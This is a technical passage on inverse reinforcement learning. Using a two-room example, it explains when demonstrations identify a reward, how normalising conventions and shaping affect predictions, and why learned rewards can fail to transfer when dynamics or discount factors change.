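At the last decision, only the immediate reward matters. The agent chooses "go" and "stay" equally often in both rooms, so the two actions must have the same reward within each room. One decision earlier, the log-odds are 0.4 times the difference in value between the rooms with one decision left. That difference is therefore 1, and since both rooms have the same entropy bonus at the last decision, the reward in B must be 1 higher than in A. Runs of two decisions are enough to determine the state-action reward up to a constant. An agent with the log-policy reward would have chosen "go" in A with probability 0.609 even at the last decision.

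Cao and colleagues credit this approach to Kim and colleagues (2021), who analysed deterministic environments with no reward after the end. Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues allows random transitions and any known final reward, under two conditions. First, starting from the initial state, the agent must be able to be in any state at the last decision. Second, its choices must change the time it spends in each state in enough independent ways. Each sequence of actions gives a vector of expected discounted times, one for each state, and these vectors must span as many dimensions as there are states. With two states, A and B, and two decisions starting in A, "stay" gives 1.5 in A and 0 in B, while "go" gives 1.1 in A and 0.4 in B. The two vectors are independent, so the second condition holds.

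The two robot arms that alternate moves fail the first condition. After a given number of steps, only one arm's positions are possible, so we can't learn how the two arms' rewards compare, whatever the end date. More irregular environments may only need longer runs. For example, in one of Cao and colleagues' environments, the agent can return to its starting state in two steps or in three, and their construction uses runs of seven decisions.

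Identifying the reward this way depends mainly on the assumption that it stays the same over time. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may differ at each step, the values before the end are again arbitrary. The observer also has to know the final reward. If the agent got an extra 1 for finishing in B, the log-odds of "go" from A at the last decision would be 0.4, and an observer who assumed no final reward would wrongly infer a reward for using the door. For a transition reward, knowing the final reward fixes only the averages over next states, so the data still don't determine how the reward is split between success and failure.

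### Combining different kinds of data

An analyst can also collect different kinds of data without changing the environment. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that combining incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone, because the combination separates every pair that either source can separate.

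Q-values and the returns of complete episodes, for example, leave fewer rewards possible together than either does alone. Suppose every episode in the two rooms starts in A. The Q-values leave 4 of the 8 numbers in a transition reward free: the two splits between success and failure and the two impossible transitions. Episode returns leave 3 free: the value of Φ(B) and the two impossible transitions. On the possible transitions, a change that alters neither the Q-values nor the returns must be shaping that keeps every average reward the same. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 changes the average for "go" from A by 0.4·Φ(B), so Φ(B) must be zero, and only the two impossible transitions remain free.

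With unlimited data, a second source adds nothing if the first already separates all the rewards that the second can. Soft-optimal demonstrations in the two rooms leave shaping and redistribution undetermined, while Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories from A leave only shaping undetermined, apart from the rewards of impossible transitions. Adding demonstrations from the same house to those comparisons may help when data are scarce, but it can't identify anything new. Demonstrations by someone with a different discount factor would identify more, because they determine Φ up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a fixed environment, and likewise suggest combining data from several environments.

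### Selecting a reward by convention

Often none of this evidence is available. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been one of the world's highest and has varied little. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax had to infer drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax.

Economic models of repeated choice commonly fix the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state. For example, Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines estimates the cost of a replacement under such a convention. In the two-room example, if "stay" is the anchor and its reward is 0, the reward of "go" must be 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B, as shown in the third section.

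*Efficient Inference* generalises the anchor action. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν(a|s), which need not be the demonstrator's, and fixes the average reward under it in each state at a known number g(s). A reference policy that always takes one action gives the anchor convention. One that takes all actions equally often, with g = 0, makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. For every choice of ν and g, exactly one reward satisfies the convention and fits the demonstrations:

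f(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ ν(b|s) · q(s,b), where the sum runs over all actions b

When the entropy weight is 1, q is the ordinary Q-function of the reference policy for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). The analyst can therefore compute the normalised reward by evaluating a known policy on a known reward. With "stay" as the anchor, q(A,stay) = −1.880 and q(A,go) = −1.080, which again gives a normalised reward of 0.8 for going from A.

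Another convention uses log π as the reward, which sets the soft-optimal value of every state to zero. The table compares these conventions in the two rooms. The last column gives the best achievable return from B minus the best achievable return from A, without entropy bonuses.

| Reward | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | Advantage of starting in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.111 |
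| "Stay" pays 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.889 |
| "Go" pays 0 | −0.308 | 0 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.342 |
| Rewards in each room sum to 0 | −0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | −0.222 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.940 | −0.495 | −0.495 | −0.940 | 0 |

All five rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy. But someone who read the second row literally would conclude that the agent enjoys going through the door from A, dislikes going through it from B, and would rather start in A. From the third row, they would conclude that the agent would rather start in B. The demonstrations support none of these conclusions, which come from the conventions.

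No demonstrations can contradict a convention, because exactly one reward satisfies each convention whatever the demonstrator does. Evidence from a second house, however, can conflict with the assumed model, as it did when the agent got a bonus for getting through the door.

The same equation becomes evidence if the analyst has measured g. Suppose a separate experiment establishes that "stay" has a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. With those numbers in place of the two zeros, the formula gives 0 for going from A and 1 for going from B, which is the true reward. *Efficient Inference* mentions this possibility for data sets that record rewards under a known policy. It also notes that domain knowledge may justify an anchor, since it can be reasonable to give an outside option, such as not buying anything, an immediate reward of zero. "Stay" in the two rooms is a bad candidate for a zero reward because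 the agent wants to stay in B.

Some conventions only choose units or a starting point. The data determine the reward only relative to the entropy weight, so setting that weight to 1 fixes the unit of reward. In the economists' version of the model, fixing the average of the random shocks chooses the starting point. Kang sets this average to zero and shows that any other value would shift all Q-values by the same constant and leave the choices unchanged.

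### What does not depend on the convention

Any two rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy differ by expected shaping, which changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state. The difference in return between two policies is therefore the same under every convention. For example, an agent starting in A could stay there forever, or go until the door opens and then stay in B. Under the true reward, the expected returns of these two policies are 0 and 0.889. With "stay" set to 0, the returns are the same, but the 0.889 now comes from the rewards for using the door. Under the log-policy reward, they are −1.880 and −0.991, which also differ by 0.889.

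*Efficient Inference* uses this to compare policies with the log-policy reward alone, without identifying the true reward. The method also predicts what the agent would do if some actions became unavailable, such as when a shop withdraws a product, and how much the agent would lose. The discount factor and the effects of the remaining actions must stay the same. With a different door, the five rewards in the table may no longer imply the same behaviour or give a policy the same value.

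## Using the learned reward where the dynamics have changed

Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour once the door changes. Whether this matters depends on where the analyst will use the learned reward and for what purpose.

### When nothing changes

If the environment and the discount factor stay the same, nearly every data source described so far is enough to compute an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues name one exception, comparisons by people who never make mistakes. In the earlier betting example, such people's ranking of the outcomes did not show whether the bet was worth taking. But in the two rooms, ties between fragments make an errorless ranking good enough.

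Demonstrations by an agent that never errs are also enough, provided that it sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. If it always takes the left of two equally good paths, an analyst who assumes that it takes every optimal action will wrongly conclude that the right-hand path is worse. An agent trained on the learned reward will then take the left path too. Skalse and colleagues consider this mistake mild because the learned reward still makes no bad action look optimal.

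Training may stop at a policy that is good but not optimal, so the learned reward should also rank suboptimal policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations guarantee a correct ranking, and that optimal demonstrations do not unless the environment has one state and two actions. For example, suppose each run in the two rooms starts in A or B with equal probability. Under the true reward, never moving and always trying the door both have an expected return of 1. The reward constructed in the second section has the same optimal policy, but it gives −7 for staying in A and −0.1 for going from B. Under that reward, never moving has a return of −7 and always trying the door has a return of −0.1, so it ranks two equally good policies differently.

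The analyst's model of the demonstrator can also be somewhat wrong. According to Skalse and Abate, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will still find the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and the optimal ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the analyst can be wrong only about the noise level, an error that just multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The same holds for an analyst who assumes soft-optimal choices. If the analyst instead assumes that the demonstrator never errs, that assumption must be exactly right.

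### Four rewards and a stiffer door

Suppose that "go" works half the time, as in the previous section's second house. An analyst wants to use a reward learned in the old house to predict how often the same soft-optimal agent will choose "go" in A. All four rewards below fit the old behaviour perfectly.

Write x for the log-odds of "go" in A, and D for the value of B minus the value of A. Trying the door now raises the chance of being in B by 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5, so

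x = f(A,go) − f(A,stay) + 0.25·D

For the first three rewards, the log-odds in B are −x. The two value equations then give, by the same steps as in the first section,

D = 2·[f(B,stay) − f(A,stay) − x]

The true reward gives x = 0.25·D and D = 2·(1 − x). Substituting for D gives x = 0.5 − 0.5x, so x = 0.333 and the agent will actually choose "go" with probability 0.583.

The log-policy reward still gives x = 0.444 and a probability of 0.609. It gives every state a value of zero under any dynamics, so an agent that pursues it always repeats the old policy.

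The anchored reward, which sets "stay" to 0 by convention, gives 0.8 for going from A and −0.8 for going from B. Then x = 0.8 + 0.25·D and D = −2x, so x = 0.533 and the predicted probability is 0.630. The real agent tries the door less often when the door sticks, but this reward predicts that it will try more often. Under the anchored reward, A is the better room because the agent collects 0.8 for each attempt there, and a door that sticks more lets it stay and collect more.

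The fourth reward adds 1 to the true reward when "go" from A succeeds and subtracts 4 when it fails. These adjustments average zero with the old door and 0.5·1 − 0.5·4 = −1.5 with the new one. The log-odds in B are no longer the negative of those in A, so we have to solve for D numerically, which gives D = 2.24. Then x = −1.5 + 0.56 = −0.94, and the probability is 0.28.

If the goal is an optimal policy rather than a prediction, the first three rewards are still good enough, because the best policy under each is to go from A and stay in B. The fourth reward isn't good enough, because it makes trying the door from A worthwhile only if the door works more than two thirds of the time, so an agent trained on it would now stay in A forever.

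A bigger change makes the second and third rewards fail as well. Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "stay" changes rooms with probability 0.8 and "go" keeps the agent where it is. An agent with the true reward would choose "stay" in A and "go" in B. An agent with the anchored reward would choose "go" in A, collecting 0.8 at every step without leaving, and "stay" in B to get back to A. An agent with the log-policy reward would do the same, because that reward is higher for the actions the demonstrator favored in each room. Both agents would end up in A, the room the demonstrator was trying to leave.

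### How far the new behaviour can be wrong

The payments of 1 and −4 were only one choice. Let the extra payment be x₁ for success and x₂ for failure. To go unnoticed with the old door and average L with the new one, the payments must satisfy

0.8·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ = 0

0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ = L

These equations have a solution for every L. For L = −1.5 the solution is 1 and −4, and for L = 3 it is −2 and 8. So the demonstrations place no limit on the average reward for trying the new door.

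Skalse and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 4.2. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target average for each state and action, there is a reward that differs from the true one only by redistribution under the old dynamics and has the target averages under the new dynamics wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The proof uses the pair of equations above. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so an analyst can always choose reward values for the possible next states that have one given average under the first distribution and another under the second.

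Every data source that cannot detect redistribution has this problem, including all the kinds of demonstrations described earlier. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They find that after any change in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit the old data include some that are 1 apart, the maximum, in the new environment.

The result holds even for a door that works 79 percent of the time instead of 80, because it puts no limit on the size of rewards. For the average to be −1.5 behind the 79 percent door, the rewards have to be 30 for success and −120 for failure. In general, the average changes by the change in the success probability times the difference between the two rewards. If the analyst knows that the two rewards differ by at most 2, the average moves by at most 0.02 behind the 79 percent door and 0.6 behind the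 50 percent door. So a small change in dynamics is safe if the analyst has some independent reason to rule out extreme rewards.

Comparisons between trajectories can avoid the problem if people judge by summed reward. Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories then determine the reward on possible transitions up to potential shaping, which is harmless under new dynamics. Every reward that fits these comparisons therefore predicts the correct 0.583. If people judge by regret, comparisons reveal no more than Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, so the correct prediction is no longer guaranteed.

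Even comparisons by summed reward can't identify the rewards of transitions that were impossible before. Suppose a draught in the new house sometimes carries the agent from A to B when it chooses "stay". No data from the old house can show how the agent would value that transition, unless the analyst assumes the reward doesn't depend on where the agent ends up. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the new environment has entirely different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

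### Why shaping seems both safe and unsafe

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities. But *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the dynamics change, knowing a state-action reward up to shaping is not enough, and the analyst must know it up to a constant. These two results appear to conflict, since shaping can do more than add a constant.

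The anchored reward shows how they are connected. Applying potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 to the true reward gives a transition reward of 1 for each move from A to B, −1 for each move from B to A, and 0 for staying in the same room. Averaging this reward over next states with the old door gives the anchored reward: 0.8·1 = 0.8 for "go" from A, 0.8·(−1) = −0.8 for "go" from B, and 0 for "stay".

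The transition reward also works with the new door if we skip the averaging. "Go" then has an expected reward of 0.5 from A, instead of 0.8, and −0.5 from B. The equations become x = 0.5 + 0.25·D and D = −2x, so x = 0.333 and the predicted probability is the correct 0.583. The averaging therefore causes the error, because it turns a reward for entering B into a reward for trying to enter B. This averaging is a next-state redistribution, so it is safe only with the old door.

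Ng, Harada and Russell's result concerns shaping before averaging. A state-action reward can contain shaping only in averaged form, and the averages come from the old dynamics. For the two rooms, we can calculate the resulting error for every state-action reward that fits the demonstrations. If Φ(B) − Φ(A) = k, the reward behaves in the new house like the true reward plus a bonus of 0.15·k for trying the door from A and a charge of the same size for trying it from B. (The 0.15 is the discount factor times the drop in the success probability, 0.5·0.3.) The equations then give

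x = 0.333 + 0.1·k

The anchored reward has k = 2 and the log-policy reward has k = 1.111. These values reproduce the predicted log-odds of 0.533 and 0.444, respectively. Since k can be any number, so can the prediction. If k is below −3.33, even the predicted optimal policy is reversed, so that the agent stays in A and leaves B. The prediction is right only for k = 0, when Φ is constant and the reward differs from the true one by a constant.

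A state-action reward is still less ambiguous than a transition reward. In this example, one unknown number, k, determines the state-action reward's errors in both rooms. Redistribution in a transition reward can make the averages for "go" from A and "go" from B wrong independently of each other.

*Identifiability and Generalizability* (Theorem 4.12) covers environments with safety rules, such as a limit on how often the agent may visit certain states. For demonstrators with an entropy bonus, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations produce the same behaviour under every small change in the transition probabilities and under any limits if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. The proof uses two slightly different sets of transition probabilities, chosen so that only rewards differing by a constant produce the same behaviour under both. With more than one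 state and no restriction on the state-action reward, demonstrations from one environment never determine the reward up to a constant.

The paper therefore suggests restricting the candidate rewards in advance, for example to weighted sums of known features. The demonstrations then determine the reward exactly if no nonzero reward in the restricted class is a combination of expected shaping and the costs that define the safety rules. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities and the rules can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix.

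The restriction helped in a test on the 36-cell grid. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and two rules limited the time the agent could spend in certain areas. One class of candidate rewards allowed rewards only in the 20 cells at the edge of the grid, and the other allowed them in every cell. Both classes were state-only, but only the first passed the rank check. After the rules were lifted, behaviour computed from the reward learned in the first class matched the best possible result up to rounding error. Behaviour from the second class fell short by 0.0017, measured in reward plus entropy bonus. When the learning algorithm ignored the rules, the shortfalls rose to 0.29 for the first class and 0.59 for the second. The test changed only the rules, so it does not show how well the learned rewards would work under different transition probabilities.

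Even the unknown constant matters if the agent can end the run in the new environment, as in the earlier example where the agent earned the most reward by never reaching its goal.

### A different discount factor

Potential shaping is harmless for one discount factor only. Suppose an analyst learns a shaped reward from an agent with discount factor γ₁ and gives it to an agent with discount factor γ₂. The shaped reward equals

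R(s,a,s') + [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (γ₂ − γ₁)·Φ(s')

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping for the new agent. The last part is an unwanted charge for arriving in s'.

The reward of 1 for entering B and −1 for leaving it, which worked with the new door, gives wrong predictions with the old door if the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The change adds an unwanted penalty of 0.4·2 = 0.8 for every step that ends in B. This affects behaviour in the same way as a penalty of 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 for every step spent in B, so B is in effect only 0.111 better than A. The predicted probability of "go" from A is 0.524, but the true probability is 0.706. A patient agent rewarded only for entering B has little reason to hurry, because arriving one step later loses it just a tenth of the reward.

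A larger potential also changes the optimal policy. If Φ(B) is 3 instead of 2, the charge outweighs the reward for being in B, and a patient agent would rather stay in A. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any change of discount factor, however small, as long as the agent's actions affect the next state in at least one state. Again, the smaller the change, the more extreme the reward has to be. For a change from 0.5 to 0.51, Φ(B) would have to exceed 51.

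The table gives the predicted probability of "go" from A for each reward under the two changes.

| Reward | Original house | Door works half the time | Discount factor 0.9, original door |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.609 | 0.583 | 0.706 |
| 1 for entering B, −1 for leaving | 0.609 | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| True reward, plus 1 or −4 for "go" from A | 0.609 | 0.28 | 0.706 |
| Anchored reward | 0.609 | 0.630 | 0.524 |
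| Logarithm of the policy | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.609 |

Shaping causes errors when the discount factor changes, and redistribution causes errors when the door changes. The last two rewards combine shaping and redistribution, so they are wrong in both columns.

If people compare fragments by summed reward, their Boltzmann comparisons rule out both kinds of change, so a reward learned from them works in either case. A state-only reward learned from demonstrations also works in either case if the true reward is state-only and the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. The analyst must know the original discount factor to compute this state-only reward.

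### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine designed their adversarial method of 2017 to learn rewards that would survive a change in dynamics. Their classifier gives each transition a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g and h are both learned functions of the state. The idea is that h absorbs the shaping, so that the analyst can keep g as the reward and throw h away.

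This works in the two rooms if the door always opens. In A, the soft-optimal agent then chooses "go" over "stay" with log-odds of 0.5. Kang showed that a perfectly trained classifier gives each action a score of log π, so the scores for "go" and "stay" in A must differ by 0.5. In the formula above, they differ by 0.5·[h(B) − h(A)], so h(B) − h(A) = 1. The score for "stay" is g(s) − 0.5·h(s), and it is 0.5 higher in B than in A. Therefore g(B) − g(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the true difference in reward between the rooms.

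Using the learned reward under changed dynamics succeeds only because g depends on the state alone. If g could also depend on the action, the classifier could fit the same scores with h = 0 and g = log π, and an agent trained on g would repeat the old policy.

Fu, Luo and Levine tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved, so the old route no longer worked. In the other, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs and needed a new way of walking. In both tasks, agents trained on the state-only reward did much better than agents trained on a reward that could also depend on the action. The theory predicts this, because a reward for the old actions is of little use when the task requires different ones.

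The fourth section described Cao and colleagues' objection to the method's condition on linked states. The form of the score causes another problem when outcomes are random. Suppose the door sometimes fails to open. The ideal score for "go" from A is log π(go|A) whether or not the door opens, but the term γh(s') depends on the outcome unless h(A) = h(B). If h(A) = h(B), "go" and "stay" have the same score, although the agent prefers "go". No choice of g and h fits both requirements, so the classifier can only approximate the ideal score. Cao and colleagues' equations for state-only rewards avoid this problem by using the expected value of the next state, but the analyst then needs to know the transition probabilities.

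### Transferring a reward estimated from limited data

Even an analyst who has settled on one reward has to estimate it from limited data, and errors in the estimate carry over to the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to reduce these errors. They assume that the state-action reward is the same in both environments, but the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight of the entropy bonus may differ. The analyst has expert demonstrations from the first environment and transition records without rewards from the second.

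The obvious approach is to estimate an anchored reward from the demonstrations, then compute a policy for it in the new environment. But the values estimated in the first step never satisfy their equations exactly, and the remaining error becomes part of the reward used in the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. This adds a correction that cancels the effect of that error when it is small, but not the effect of wrongly estimated transition probabilities.

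They compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. To create the second environment, they changed the probabilities of clinical changes but made no new transitions possible. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and 25,000 episodes from the new environment, the joint approach estimated the new state values much more accurately, reducing the mean squared error from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting policy made only slightly better treatment decisions, and its shortfall fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

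Both approaches estimate the same anchored reward, and Hao and colleagues also use that reward to define the shortfall, so a small shortfall doesn't show that the anchor was right. In the two-room example, if an analyst set the reward for "stay" to 0, more data would bring the prediction closer to 0.630 and shrink the measured error, but the real agent would still go from A with probability 0.583.

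The anchor in the sepsis simulator is the action of giving no treatment. An analyst of real hospital records who set that action's reward to 0 in every state would be assuming that an untreated step is equally good for a healthy patient and a critically ill one. A reward that depends on the patient's condition would be more plausible, and the method allows it, but the analyst would have to get its values from a source other than the demonstrations.

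### What the state-only assumption costs

A state-only reward avoids most of these problems, as long as the agent doesn't care which actions it takes. The agent in the fourth section does care, because it also loses 0.2 each time it tries the door. With the stiffer door, the best-fitting state-only reward (B worth 1.04 more than A) predicts that this agent will go from A with probability 0.586, but the true probability is 0.536. Assuming that the agent repeats its old behaviour gives 0.566, which is closer. The state-only reward predicts a drop of 0.027, close to the true drop of 0.030, but it fits the old behaviour poorly.

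The analyst could have noticed that poor fit in the old house. The mistake is harder to notice when the changes in reward cancel, for example when leaving A lowers the reward by 0.2 and leaving B raises it by 0.2. A state-only reward then fits the old behaviour perfectly, but it predicts a probability of 0.562 for the new door when the true probability is 0.550.

These errors are small because the hidden costs are small and the door still works fairly often. If the door works less often, the missing cost can change which action is best. For the agent that loses 0.2 per attempt, B is worth 2 and staying in A is worth 0, so an attempt that succeeds with probability p gains 0.5·p·2 = p before the cost. The agent therefore does best to stay in A when the door works less than one time in five. A state-only reward cannot represent the cost of trying, so an agent trained on it would keep trying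 however rarely the door opened.

A state-action reward can represent this penalty, but demonstrations from one house don't determine it. With demonstrations from a second house, as in the previous section, the analyst would learn that each attempt lowers the reward by 0.2 and could then work out when a third door would not be worth trying.
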